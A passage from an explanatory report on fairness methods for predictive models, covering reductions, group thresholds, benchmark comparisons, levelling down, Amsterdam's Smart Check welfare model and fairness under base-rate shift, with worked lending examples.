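3. Retrain with the new costs, and repeat until further changes in δ or the model would gain almost nothing.
4. Keep all the models. For each new applicant, pick one of them at random and use its decision.

The lender's four kinds of record show what happens. The model again doesn't see the group, and both kinds of mistake cost the same.

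| δ | Scores that the model flags | Flag rate, A | Flag rate, B | Mistakes among 2,000 applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.20 | 0.80 | 50% | 8% | 352 |
| 0.20 to 0.83 | 0.80 and 0.40 | 50% | 32% | 400 |
| 0.83 to 0.90 | 0.40 | 0% | 24% | 748 |

If the lender sets ε at 15 points, the two groups may differ by 30. No row of the table has a gap of 30 points, but δ will hover around 0.20 and the algorithm will alternate between the models in the top two rows. Using each model for half of the applicants gives flag rates of 50% and 20%, with 376 mistakes on average. An applicant with a score of 0.40 is flagged at random, with a 50% chance.

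The best mixture for exact demographic parity uses the model in the middle row four times out of seven and the one in the bottom row otherwise. It flags 29% of each group and makes about 549 mistakes. But the lender would refuse everyone with a 40% risk of default and only 57% of those with an 80% risk. This happens because the model isn't given anyone's group and uses the records as a stand-in. Of the 580 people who score 0.80, 500 are in A, while everyone who scores 0.40 is in B. A lender that could use the group directly would refuse 320 people in each group, starting with the highest scores, and make 508 mistakes.

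Agarwal and colleagues prove that, with enough data and enough rounds, the mixture is nearly as accurate as the best rule of its type that meets the constraint. The constraint holds less exactly for new applicants than for the training data. This difference typically shrinks with the square root of the group's size, so it is about ten times as large for a group of 100 people as for a group of 10,000.

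The reductions method was tested on data about incomes, reoffending, bar exam results and Dutch occupations, using logistic regression and gradient-boosted trees. It matched or beat the alternatives, within statistical uncertainty. Reweighing often left a substantial gap between groups. Post-processing removed the gap but sometimes made more mistakes than the reductions method did when its gap was similarly small.

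The developer needs group labels for the training data and the ability to retrain the model many times, but doesn't have to change the training algorithm. To avoid random decisions, the developer can try a grid of values for the penalties for violating the fairness criterion and keep the single model with the best trade-off. This is easy with two groups, where demographic parity needs one penalty value and equalized odds needs two. With four groups, demographic parity needs three and equalized odds needs six, and Agarwal and colleagues found that the search required too much computation.

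Adversarial training acts on the features that a neural network learns. One network turns each record into features and predicts the outcome from them, while another is trained to predict the person's group from those features. Training rewards the first network for accurate predictions and penalises it when the second predicts the group correctly. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) classes this as mainly a way to improve group fairness. Smola and Smola showed that when base rates differ, the features cannot hide the group completely and still be useful.

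### Changing the thresholds

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, leave the model unchanged and adjust only how its scores become decisions. They plot a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve for each group, which shows the false positive rate (horizontal axis) and true positive rate (vertical axis) at every possible threshold. The lender's calibrated scores give these points.

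| Threshold | Group A: FPR and TPR | Group B: FPR and TPR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 (flags nobody) | 0% and 0% | 0% and 0% |
| 0.50 | 20% and 80% | 2% and 32% |
| 0.30 | 20% and 80% | 20% and 80% |
| 0.10 | 100% and 100% | 24% and 84% |
| 0 (flags everyone) | 100% and 100% | 100% and 100% |

The lender can also choose at random between two thresholds, which lets it reach any point on the straight line between the points for those thresholds. Joining the points gives the upper edge of what it can achieve in that group. It can reach everything between that edge and the diagonal, where the two rates are equal and the flags are no better than chance.

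Equal opportunity requires two points at the same height, one on each group's curve. If the scores take many values, the lender can always find such points by giving each group its own fixed threshold. It can also achieve demographic parity this way, by choosing thresholds that flag the same share of each group. Because the lender's scores take only a few values, it would sometimes need to break ties between people with the same score.

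Equalized odds is harder because both groups must be at the same point, and that point must be achievable for both. The best choice is on the lower of the two curves. The lender's curves happen to touch at 20% and 80%, where a fixed threshold of 0.30 works for everyone. In most real data, the group with the higher curve has to be moved down to a point that no fixed threshold gives.

Suppose the lender gets better data on group B, and a new model flags 90% of B's defaulters and 10% of its repayers. Group A stays at 80% and 20%. If the new model gives only a yes-or-no flag, the lender can restore equalized odds by reversing the model's decision for one in eight applicants in B, chosen at random. The true positive rate in B is then 0.9 × 7/8 + 0.1 × 1/8 = 80%, and the false positive rate is 0.1 × 7/8 + 0.9 × 1/8 = 20%. The lender makes 200 mistakes in B instead of the 100 it would make by following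 the new model, so it gains nothing from the better data. If the model gave a finer score, the lender would reverse fewer decisions at random by using two thresholds in B. It would approve everyone below the lower threshold, refuse everyone above the upper one and decide at random for the people in between.

Hardt and colleagues see this as an advantage because it gives the lender a reason to collect better data on A. Under equalized odds, the lender can't profit from predicting well in one group until it predicts equally well in the other. They recommend post-processing only when better data and features are no longer an option.

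They also estimated what each criterion would cost a lender, using 301,536 US credit scores from 2003 and four racial groups. A person counted as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account within the next 18 to 24 months, and a loan was profitable only if the chance of repayment was at least 82%. Here the flag is an approval, so equal opportunity means that people who would repay are equally likely to get a loan in each group.

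| Rule | How it sets thresholds | Share of the maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| No use of race | one for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | one per group | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | random between two per group | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | one per group | 69.8% |

The lender makes the maximum profit by giving each group its own most profitable threshold. Equalized odds costs more than twice as much as equal opportunity because the scores predict most accurately for white borrowers, and the lender has to give up that extra accuracy. The percentages depend heavily on the 82% cutoff, so they are a poor guide to what another lender would lose.

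### Why simple thresholds can be close to optimal

Hardt and colleagues proved that a rule that uses only a person's score and group can do as well as any other rule that satisfies equalized odds, if the score is the best possible estimate of the probability of the outcome given the person's record and group. Any rule that satisfies equalized odds, however complicated, can be converted into one that uses only score and group. To decide about someone, the new rule applies the original rule to the record of a random person from the same group with the same score. Since the two people are equally likely to default, the error rates in each group stay the same on average.

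In practice, scores are only estimates of the ideal score, but using a good estimate adds little loss. Suppose that, at every threshold, an estimated score's error rates are within one percentage point of the ideal score's in each group. If the worst mistake has a loss of 1, then by the theorem the estimate adds at most 2√2 × 0.01, or about 0.03, to the average loss per person.

The guarantee is weak for a poor score. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, showed that correcting a model after training can be highly suboptimal. For example, a model limited to one feature might use one that mainly reveals the group instead of another that predicts almost as well in both groups. No choice of thresholds can recover the unused feature, whereas a constraint during training could have led the model to use it. How much this matters in practice depends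 on how often real models are that far from the ideal.

### What large comparisons found

In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) argued that earlier comparisons were unfair to post-processing in two ways. Researchers often gave their new method a better underlying model. They also compared a method that allowed a small gap with post-processing that allowed none, and allowing no gap lowers accuracy more.

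To fix the tolerance problem, Cruz and Hardt wrote a linear program that finds the best group thresholds for any permitted gap. To fix the other problem, they used a procedure they call unprocessing, which takes a model trained with a fairness constraint and finds the group thresholds that maximize its accuracy, however large the gap becomes. Suppose a constrained model has 78% accuracy and a gap of 5 points, while an ordinary model has 82% and 30 points. Neither is better on both measures. If unprocessing raises the constrained model's accuracy only to 80%, its scores are less informative than the ordinary model's. Post-processing the ordinary model to a gap of 5 points should then do at least as well as the constrained model.

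The study paired four standard kinds of model with five fairness methods, including the reductions method and two ways of changing the data. This gave 20 combinations, counting the models used without a fairness method. Each combination was trained with 50 different settings, which made 1,000 models per experiment and 11,000 across 11 experiments on six datasets. The main experiments used US census data to predict income, employment, health insurance coverage, commuting time and changes of address. Each had 0.6 to 2.3 million records and covered four racial groups.

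In every case, adjusting the group thresholds of the model that was most accurate after unprocessing matched or beat all 1,000 models at every permitted gap, within the 95% confidence intervals. The methods that changed the data did poorly, and one achieved small gaps only with a large loss of accuracy. The main version of the reductions method was among the best of the other methods, but took about ten times as long to train as an ordinary model.

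On three of the five census tasks, though, the most accurate model after unprocessing had been trained with a fairness method. Cruz and Hardt infer that these methods helped by finding more accurate scores, and note that their extra computation may have given them an advantage.

The evidence is strong for the setting studied, where the goal was equalized odds on large tabular datasets and each person's group was known at the time of decision. The best models were always gradient-boosted trees, and their scores were probably close to the ideal that the theorem requires. Smaller datasets and weaker models are a harder test for post-processing.

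Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Begins with Data*, used a much wider range of data. They made 136 test cases by pairing 44 datasets, of 118 to 3.2 million records each, with different protected attributes. In each case they trained an ordinary logistic regression and seven fairness methods on five random splits of the data, for a total of 5,440 models. No method was consistently best. Grid search, adversarial training and a method that learns fair features tended to rank well, but their ranks varied widely between cases, and the fair-features method sometimes failed to produce a usable model. Many corrections changed the measures by no more than one percentage point.

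Cruz and Hardt found that this same fair-features method greatly reduced accuracy. The results differ partly because the two studies had different aims. Cruz and Hardt looked for the best trade-off a determined developer could reach, so they tuned every method and compared models at the same gap. Simson and colleagues compared each method's result with an ordinary logistic regression, which is closer to how someone would use a standard software package. They applied group thresholds to a logistic regression, the weakest kind of model in Cruz and Hardt's experiments, and didn't use unprocessing. They also call their results illustrative. Their study therefore doesn't refute the finding about post-processing, but it shows that a developer can't rely on a ranking from someone else's data.

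Simson and colleagues also tried to predict when each method would work. The most useful clue for equalized odds was how well the other features predicted the protected attribute. The difference in base rates mattered a lot for some methods and hardly at all for others.

Narrower studies mostly support simple approaches:

- *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) tried 10,000 pairs of group thresholds on a logistic regression for a standard income dataset. The best pairs clearly beat a method that balances fairness and accuracy during training. It selected and evaluated the pairs on the same records, which flatters them slightly.
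- *Where to Intervene?* (2026) trained models on synthetic data designed to protect people's privacy. Post-processing was the most reliable of the three approaches, although a version that tries to preserve calibration was erratic.
- *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) covered images, which Cruz and Hardt had left out. Carefully tuned ordinary training did about as well as the specialised fairness methods, and no method won on every dataset.
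- *Task-tailored Pre-processing* (2026) found that two methods that act during training had better trade-offs than its own method for changing the data.

Combining approaches doesn't seem to help much. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) constrained the training until the gap fell below a limit and then applied post-processing. The combined result usually fell between the results of the two methods used alone.

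Developers don't yet follow this evidence. Among the GitHub projects that *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (2025) examined, 45% changed the training and 38% changed the data, while only 17% used post-processing.

### Choosing a method when access is limited

Accuracy is often not the deciding factor, because a developer may lack the access that the best method needs.

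| Method | Criteria it can target | What the developer needs | Group needed for each decision? | Random decisions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | demographic parity, roughly | training data with groups; one retraining | no | no |
| Reductions | demographic parity, equal opportunity, equalized odds | training data with groups; many retrainings | no | yes, unless a grid search finds one good model |
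| Fixed threshold per group | demographic parity, equal opportunity | a sample with scores and groups, and outcomes for equal opportunity | yes | only to break ties |
| Random thresholds per group | equalized odds | a sample with scores, groups and outcomes | yes | usually |

Many lenders don't know an applicant's race when they decide, and those that do may break the law by using it to set a threshold. That rules out both kinds of group threshold and favours the reductions method, or reweighing if the developer can retrain only once and demographic parity is the goal. The trade-off is worse when decisions can't use the group. In the lender's case, demographic parity led to 549 mistakes without the group and 508 with it. All these methods still need the group in the training data, and Agarwal and colleagues left open what to do when it is missing there too.

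*CAFP* (2026) proposes a different way to avoid needing group labels at the time of decision. If the model takes the protected attribute as an input, the developer runs it once with each value of the attribute and averages the two predictions. This removes the attribute's direct effect but not the effect of other inputs correlated with it, which the Kamiran and Calders experiments suggest can account for most of the gap.

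A hospital or school that buys a model from a vendor usually can't retrain it, so post-processing is the natural choice. It needs only a sample of people with known scores, groups and outcomes. But *Fairness Theatre* found that changing a single parameter could turn a reasonable correction into a catastrophic failure, depending on the groups' base rates. The buyer should therefore choose the thresholds on one sample, then use another to check them and see who loses from the change.

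Some organisations can train any model and know everyone's group, but can't accept random decisions. For example, a lender that must give applicants a reason for refusing them could hardly cite a random draw. It could use equal opportunity instead, which needs only one fixed threshold per group if the score is fine enough. If the lender insists on equalized odds, it can allow a small gap between the groups' error rates. In an example from Cruz and Hardt, a tolerance of five percentage points was enough to remove the need for random decisions.

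## Who gains and who loses when a disparity is reduced

A gap between two groups can shrink because the worse-off group's rate improves or because the better-off group's rate gets worse. The methods in the previous section are all designed to reduce the gap, and most are also designed to keep accuracy high, but neither goal guarantees that anyone ends up better off.

### Two ways to close the same gap

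At a threshold of 0.50, the hypothetical lender refuses 20% of the people in group A who would repay and 2% of those in group B. It can equalise those rates by refusing more people in B or by lending to more people in A.

| Policy | Repayers refused in A | Repayers refused in B | Loans that default | All mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 0.50 for everyone | 100 of 500 (20%) | 16 of 800 (2%) | 236 | 352 |
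| Also refuse the 240 people in B who score 0.40 | 100 (20%) | 160 (20%) | 140 | 400 |
| Lend to 450 of the 500 people refused in A, at random | 10 (2%) | 16 (2%) | 596 | 622 |

Both corrections bring the gap to zero. Under the first, the lender refuses 144 more repayers in B, and no one in A benefits. Under the second, it lends to 90 more repayers in A, but also to 360 people who default. A developer who wants to remove the gap with the fewest mistakes will choose the first.

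*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) uses "levelling down" to mean reducing a disparity by making the better-off group worse off without helping the other group. The term comes from a philosophical objection to valuing equality for its own sake. The objection is that someone who valued only equality would rather everyone be equally badly off than unequally well off. The paper's main example is a screening tool that misses more lung cancers in Black patients than in white patients. A hospital can flag more Black patients until the extra cancers found no longer justify the extra false alarms. If a gap remains, the hospital can close it by flagging fewer white patients, but this misses more cancers among white patients without finding any more among Black patients.

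Levelling down happens because a criterion such as equal opportunity requires two groups' rates to match but can be met at any level. Developers usually set the level by choosing the most accurate model that meets the criterion. Changing decisions in the least certain cases reduces accuracy the least, and both groups contain such cases. The most accurate solution therefore often raises one group's rate and lowers the other's.

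Mittelstadt and colleagues reproduced this with the introductory examples from two widely used toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. In Fairlearn, they used the reductions method on income data and allowed deeper decision trees than the guide does. One group's rate rose and the other's fell whether they equalised flag rates, true positive rates or true negative rates. Reweighing in IBM's toolkit had the same effect. These few demonstrations don't show how common the problem is, and the researchers accept that they couldn't tell from the results whether the losses were necessary. They also cite a study of image classifiers by Zietlow and colleagues in which most fairness methods narrowed the gap in true positive rates by lowering the average rate in every group.

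Making one group worse off to reduce a disparity can sometimes be justified. A college that can't afford to fund every sports team as generously as its men's football team may have to cut the football budget. But if a hospital has enough scanners for all its patients, missing more cancers in white patients to narrow a gap in detection rates helps no one.

The proposed remedy is to replace equality with a minimum rate for every group. For true positive rates, the condition is

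P(D = 1 | Y = 1, G = g) ≥ m, for every group g

where m is the lowest acceptable rate. Making the better-off group worse can't help to satisfy this condition. On the income data, ordinary demographic parity raised the rate of positive predictions for women and lowered it for men. A minimum set at the women's new rate gave women the same improvement, left men's results alone and was more accurate overall, although a gap remained. Closing the gap completely by raising women to the men's original rate cost more accuracy.

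Someone still has to choose the minimum and bear the cost of meeting it. If the lender decided to approve at least 90% of the applicants in each group who would repay, nothing would change in group B, where it already approves 98% of them. In group A, it would have to make 250 more loans, and 200 of those borrowers would default.

### When more approvals hurt the people approved

A default also harms the borrower. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) modelled this through credit scores. In their simulation, repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. A refusal leaves it unchanged. For someone with a risk r of default, the expected change from getting a loan is

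75 × (1 − r) − 150 × r = 75 − 225r

This is positive only when the risk is below one in three.

At its usual threshold of 0.30, the invented lender approves 500 people in group A, each with a 20% risk. Their credit scores rise by 30 points on average, which raises the group's average by 15 points. Suppose the lender then adopts demographic parity by approving 680 people in A, as many as in B. The extra 180 borrowers each have an 80% risk, and their scores fall by 105 points on average. Group A's average score now falls by 3.9 points, so the group is worse off than if the lender had approved nobody.

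Liu and colleagues showed that demographic parity and equal opportunity can each raise or lower a group's average score, depending on how risk is distributed. A lender that only maximises profit won't lower the average if it refuses everyone above the risk at which borrowers break even, but it may be too cautious. For example, a lender with a risk threshold of 10% would refuse everyone in group A, and a fairness criterion that made it lend to the people with a 20% risk would help them.

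The model covers a single round of lending and leaves out what borrowers do with the money. It also assumes that the lender estimates risk correctly. If the lender overestimates the risk in a disadvantaged group, a criterion that increases lending to that group is more likely to help it.

### Where group thresholds helped and where they harmed

Narla's evaluations of September 2026 tested Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer, a correction that sets thresholds for each group, on eight prediction tasks, including reoffending, income, bar exam results, loan defaults, use of health care and school grades. Narla applied it to standard, untuned models in 21 combinations of task and model, and compared the gaps between groups on test data before and after. Two of the tasks used the same law school records, so the eight tasks came from seven data sources.

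Flag-rate gaps changed as follows in six of the 21 cases, with demographic parity as the target.

| Task and model | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
| Bar exam, gradient-boosted trees | 34.2 points | 1.4 points |
| Use of health care, logistic regression | 6.9 | 1.3 |
| Use of health care, random forest | 8.9 | 25.3 |
| Mathematics grades, random forest | 23.5 | 36.3 |
| Farm loans, gradient-boosted trees | 0.9 | 3.1 |
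| Consumer loans, logistic regression | 1.8 | 1.9 |

The correction failed to narrow five of the 14 gaps above 20 points. It also widened three of the four gaps below 5 points. Narla concludes that developers should measure the initial gap before deciding whether to correct it. That is sensible, but the evidence that the correction harms nearly fair models is thin. The three gaps grew by only 0.1, 1.1 and 2.2 points, and the two larger increases came from the farm loans, where the groups were types of business.

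The large increases for the random forests occurred because Narla had chosen the thresholds on the training records, which those models fitted almost perfectly. With thresholds chosen on separate data, the gap after correction was 0.7 points for mathematics grades and 3.7 for health care.

Even a successful correction could lower accuracy substantially. On the bar exam data, the gradient-boosted trees lost 15.9 points of accuracy, while a random forest lost 1 point and achieved nearly the same reduction in the gap.

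The consumer loans, from Lending Club, show that the ratio between groups can improve while predicted default rates rise in every group. Before the correction, the gradient-boosted trees predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest. Afterwards the ratio was 0.97, but the share of borrowers predicted to default had risen from under 4% in every quarter to about 40%, twice the actual default rate. If a lender refused everyone flagged, the poorest borrowers would be far more likely to be refused than before. The correction wasn't solely responsible for the rise, because the software also switched to thresholds that give equal weight to accuracy on defaulters and on repayers. Narla did not test that switch without the fairness constraint.

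### What constraints would cost in Broward County

Fairness constraints can also harm people whom the model never scores. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues estimated this harm for bail decisions, using the Broward County records from the COMPAS dispute. They estimated each defendant's risk of committing a violent crime and compared rules that all detained 30% of defendants. Detaining the riskiest 30% would prevent the most violent crime, but it would mean detaining 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. The researchers then found the best rule under each of three fairness constraints.

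| Constraint | Increase in violent crime by released defendants | Share of detainees who are low-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 9% | 17% |
| Equal false positive rates | 7% | 14% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 4% | 10% |

"Low-risk" here means that the unconstrained rule would have released the person. Because the number of detainees is fixed, detaining a low-risk person means releasing a higher-risk one.

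These estimates depend on several assumptions. The researchers measured violent crime by arrests within two years, so the risk estimates share any racial bias in policing. They also included only defendants whose behaviour they could observe, who may differ from those judges kept in jail. The calculation leaves out the harms of detention, such as losing a job. The percentages compare each rule with the one that prevents the most crime, and judges in Broward County do not necessarily follow that rule. A county that replaced its judges' decisions with one of the constrained rules might therefore still see less violent crime than it does now.

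### The price of fairness when places are limited

Bail decisions don't have to detain a fixed number of people, but a hospital or a school often has a fixed number of places. Bachmat and Livni Navon (2026), in *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings*, measure the benefit of an allocation by its true positives, the number of places that go to people who need them. They define the price of a fairness criterion as

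most true positives without the criterion / most true positives with it

In the earlier example of a hospital with 300 scans, the first plan gave 200 to men and 100 to women and found 60 cancers. Demographic parity would give each sex 150 scans and find 55 cancers, so the first plan finds 1.09 times as many. Equal opportunity would give women 165 scans and find between 53 and 54 cancers, which raises the ratio to 1.12. It finds fewer cancers than demographic parity because the model is better at identifying high-risk men, so women need more scans for the same result.

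Bachmat and Livni Navon prove that when groups have equal base rates and the model identifies more high-risk people in one of them, equal opportunity gives at least as many places per person to the group where it identifies fewer. This can greatly reduce the number of high-risk people who get places. Suppose a clinic has 1,000 places and there are two groups of 10,000 people, each including 1,000 who are ill. The model identifies every ill person in the first group but can't distinguish between people in the second. Without a fairness criterion, the clinic would treat 1,000 ill people, all in the first group. Under equal opportunity, it would give 909 places to random members of the second group and treat about 182 ill people in total, a reduction by a factor of 5.5. If each group had 100,000 members and still only 1,000 ill people, the clinic would treat about 20 ill people, a reduction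 by a factor of about 50. This factor has no upper limit.

Two alternative criteria limit the price. Proportional fairness, a criterion from economics, maximises the product of the groups' true positives when there are two groups of equal size. In the clinic, it would give each group 500 places and treat 550 ill people in the smaller population or 505 in the larger one. With a calibrated score, its price for two equal groups is at most 2. The other, achievable equal opportunity, compares each group's true positives with the number the clinic could have found by giving that group every place. Its price with m groups is at most m. Here it also gives each group 500 places.

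Limiting the loss in total benefit doesn't ensure much equality, however. Proportional fairness would leave the hospital's first plan for its 300 scans unchanged, even though that plan finds a much smaller share of the women's cancers than of the men's. The results are also theoretical, so they don't show how large the loss usually is with real data.

### Similar people, different decisions

Corrections can also change how a model treats two people who are alike. Individual fairness requires similar people to get similar results, and researchers usually write it as

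difference between two people's results ≤ L × difference between the people

where L is a constant. Someone has to decide how to measure the difference between people, which is hard and depends on the purpose of the decision.

*Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* proves that adjusting scores to achieve demographic parity can violate this condition. If the original scores are distributed differently in two groups, the adjustment has to depend on the group, so some score must lead to different results in the two groups. If two people from different groups have the same record and that score, the left-hand side of the condition is positive but the right-hand side is zero, however large L is.

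The lender's most accurate way to achieve demographic parity is to refuse 320 people in each group. It would then lend to 180 of the 500 people in A with an 80% risk of default, while refusing everyone in B with a 40% risk. Some people in A would get loans even though they were twice as likely to default as people refused in B.

Correcting for group disparities conflicts with treating similar individuals alike only if the scores measure the right thing. In the health care algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score, so decisions based on the score treated equally sick people differently. A group correction there could have made decisions more consistent between individuals. Where the scores are accurate, as at the lender, a developer can train the model with penalties for both group and individual unfairness and choose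 a compromise, but the conflict remains.

### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam ran into several of these problems with Smart Check, a model it began designing in 2019 to decide which welfare applications to investigate. The city wanted to investigate fewer applications, find real errors in a larger share of those it investigated, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw later examined the project with the city's cooperation. The city ran the journalists' tests on its own data because privacy law prevented it from sharing individual records.

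Smart Check used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. It was trained on 3,400 past investigations, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). A score above 0.56 marked an application for investigation. Investigators could then demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home, and they found no wrongdoing in more than half of their cases.

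The city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, so it chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged. Figures published by Lighthouse Reports for the original model show how much this choice mattered.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants (the city's criterion) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
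| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures are worse for non-Dutch applicants and the last is worse for Dutch applicants. The city's criterion equals the false positive rate multiplied by the share of the group who needed no investigation. Judging by these figures, that share was 53% for Dutch applicants and 40% for non-Dutch applicants, so the criterion showed a smaller disparity than the false positive rate did. Non-Dutch applicants overall were 29% more likely than Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged, but among applicants who needed no investigation, non-Dutch applicants were 70% more likely to be flagged.

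In 2022 the city tested the model on recent applications, and experts rechecked the flagged ones without consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, who showed the opposite pattern and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

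The developers then reweighted the training data to weaken the link between having a non-Western nationality and needing investigation. Afterwards, Western and non-Western applicants were wrongly flagged at almost the same rate. But the gap between the two groups in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially, and so did the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants. The city had not checked whether its model treated parents differently.

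In March 2022, the Participation Council, a committee that includes welfare recipients, called for an end to the experiment. It argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

In 2023, the city piloted the model on nearly 1,600 real applications. *Researchworthiness*, the Algorithm Register's entry on the project, says that employees checked each flag and made the final decisions. The model led to more investigations than before and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation. It was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

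Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra investigations to a threshold that was too low. More than half of the training cases had been labelled as needing investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. A higher threshold could have prevented the extra investigations, but nobody has explained why the bias reversed.

Chance may be part of the explanation. If the pilot had included equal numbers of men and women, and the model had wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a rate 22% higher for women would be a gap of 2.2 percentage points, plus or minus 3.1. If it had wrongly flagged 20% of the men, the gap would be 4.4 points, plus or minus 4.1. A pilot of this size could have detected a large bias but might have missed a moderate one.

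Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about another year to test and refine the model. But Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in late November 2023. He later explained that a pilot that showed enormous bias would have been very hard to justify. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants.

Stopping the pilot protected applicants from the model's errors but returned them to the caseworkers, whose own errors had affected women and Dutch nationals more. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, objected that the city had avoided dealing with that bias. Amsterdam promised a report on the caseworkers' bias but had postponed publication several times by June 2025, according to the Pulitzer Center.

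## Whether a fairness result survives changed populations and altered inputs

In Amsterdam, the balance that reweighting had achieved between groups did not last into the pilot. A fairness test measures how a model performs on the people and records in the test data, and both can change afterwards. The model may be used on a different population (distribution shift), or somebody may slightly alter individual inputs to make it err (adversarial perturbation). The gap between groups can stay small under one kind of change and grow under the other, so the two need separate tests.

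### When only the base rates change

Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, studied a population in which the outcome becomes more or less common within a group while nothing else changes. With X for everything in a person's record, their assumption is

P(X | Y = y, G = g) is the same in the old and new populations, for each outcome y and group g

For the invented lender, this means future defaulters in group B have the same mix of incomes, debts and credit histories as past defaulters, and the same is true of future and past repayers. However, there may be more defaulters than before.

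Under this assumption, the error rates of a fixed rule cannot change. The rule's output depends only on a person's record and perhaps their group, so the true positive rate in B is the share of B's defaulters whose records the rule flags. That share is the same in the old and new populations because the defaulters' mix of records is the same and the rule flags the same records. The same argument applies to repayers and the false positive rate. If equalized odds held before, it therefore holds exactly in the new population, and a gap of seven points remains seven points.

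Flag rates and PPVs do depend on the base rate p. The earlier formulas for them can be written as

flag rate = FPR + p × (TPR − FPR)

PPV = p × TPR / flag rate

Suppose a factory closes and B's base rate of default rises from 20% to 40%. Among 1,000 applicants in B, the lender now flags 320 of 400 defaulters and 120 of 600 repayers. The table also shows the results if A's base rate rose to 70% instead. The TPR stays at 80% and the FPR at 20% in both groups in every case.

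| Base rates, A and B | Flag rates, A and B | PPVs, A and B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 20% (original) | 50% and 32% | 80% and 50% |
| 50% and 40% | 50% and 44% | 80% and 73% |
| 70% and 20% | 62% and 32% | 90% and 50% |

In the second row, the flag-rate gap falls from 18 points to 6, and the ratio of approval rates rises from 0.74 to 0.89, which would pass the four-fifths rule. The model looks fairer because more people in B are going to default, not because of anything the lender did.

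A model that satisfies demographic parity will usually lose it. Suppose the lender had achieved parity by refusing the 320 riskiest applicants in each group, which gives a TPR of 51% and an FPR of 13% in A. When B's base rate rises to 40%, the lender refuses 44% of B and still 32% of A. Asiaee and Aryan prove that parity can survive a change in base rates only if the model is uninformative or if

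change in A's base rate × (TPR − FPR in A) = change in B's base rate × (TPR − FPR in B)

Here, A's base rate would have to rise by 31 points while B's rose by 20, which would be an unlikely coincidence.

Predictive parity is just as easily lost. Chouldechova's identity implies that PPVs stay equal only if the odds of the outcome change by the same factor in both groups. At a threshold of 0.50, the lender's PPV was 80% in both groups before the factory closed. Afterward, it was 91% in B and still 80% in A.

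Asiaee and Aryan's simulations matched the algebra. As base rates changed, the equalized-odds gap stayed at about 0.03, while the flag-rate gap ranged from almost zero to more than 20 points. They also used the Adult income data, but created the new populations by resampling people within each combination of sex and income. This guaranteed that the assumption held, so the experiment couldn't show whether real populations change in this way.

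### Updating the model after base rates change

If the assumption holds, a lender can estimate the new base rate before anyone has had time to default. Rearranging the flag-rate formula gives

p = (flag rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

If a model flags 80% of positives and 20% of negatives in group B, a flag rate of 44% implies a base rate of (0.44 − 0.20)/0.60 = 40%. With 1,000 new applicants and known error rates, the 95% interval for that base rate is about ±5 points. Asiaee and Aryan use such estimates to correct the scores, then choose a new threshold for each group. In one resampled version of the Adult data, this reduced the flag-rate gap from 18.9 points to 1.3 and lowered accuracy from 84.6% to 82.1%. In their simulation, choosing new thresholds without correcting the scores worked almost as well (a gap of 2.3 points instead of 2.0). Restoring demographic parity also raised the equalized-odds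 gap there from about 0.03 to 0.15.

The correction creates a difficulty for anyone relying on equalized odds to carry over. B's old scores are no longer calibrated, because 40% of the people in B with a score of 0.20 now default. The corrected score for someone in B with an old score s is

2s / (0.75 + 1.25s)

where 2 is the ratio of the new base rate to the old one (40/20) and 0.75 is the same ratio for repayment (60/80). The scores of 0.80, 0.40, 0.20 and 0.05 become 0.91, 0.64, 0.40 and 0.12. If the lender still refuses everyone above 0.30, as its costs imply, it now also refuses the people in B who used to score 0.20. The TPR in B rises to 84% and the FPR to 24%, while both stay where they were in A.

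So equalized odds carries over only if the lender keeps its rule unchanged. That means lending to people in B with a 40% risk of default and to everyone in A with a risk below 80%. A lender that updates its scores must test the error rates again.

### When the assumption fails

The assumption is plausible when a cause becomes more common but works in the same way, as when a disease spreads without changing its symptoms. It fails if the new cases look different from the old ones. Suppose 200 people in B with excellent credit records apply for loans. They all have a score of 0.05, so the lender approves them. Their employer then lays them off, which doubles B's base rate.

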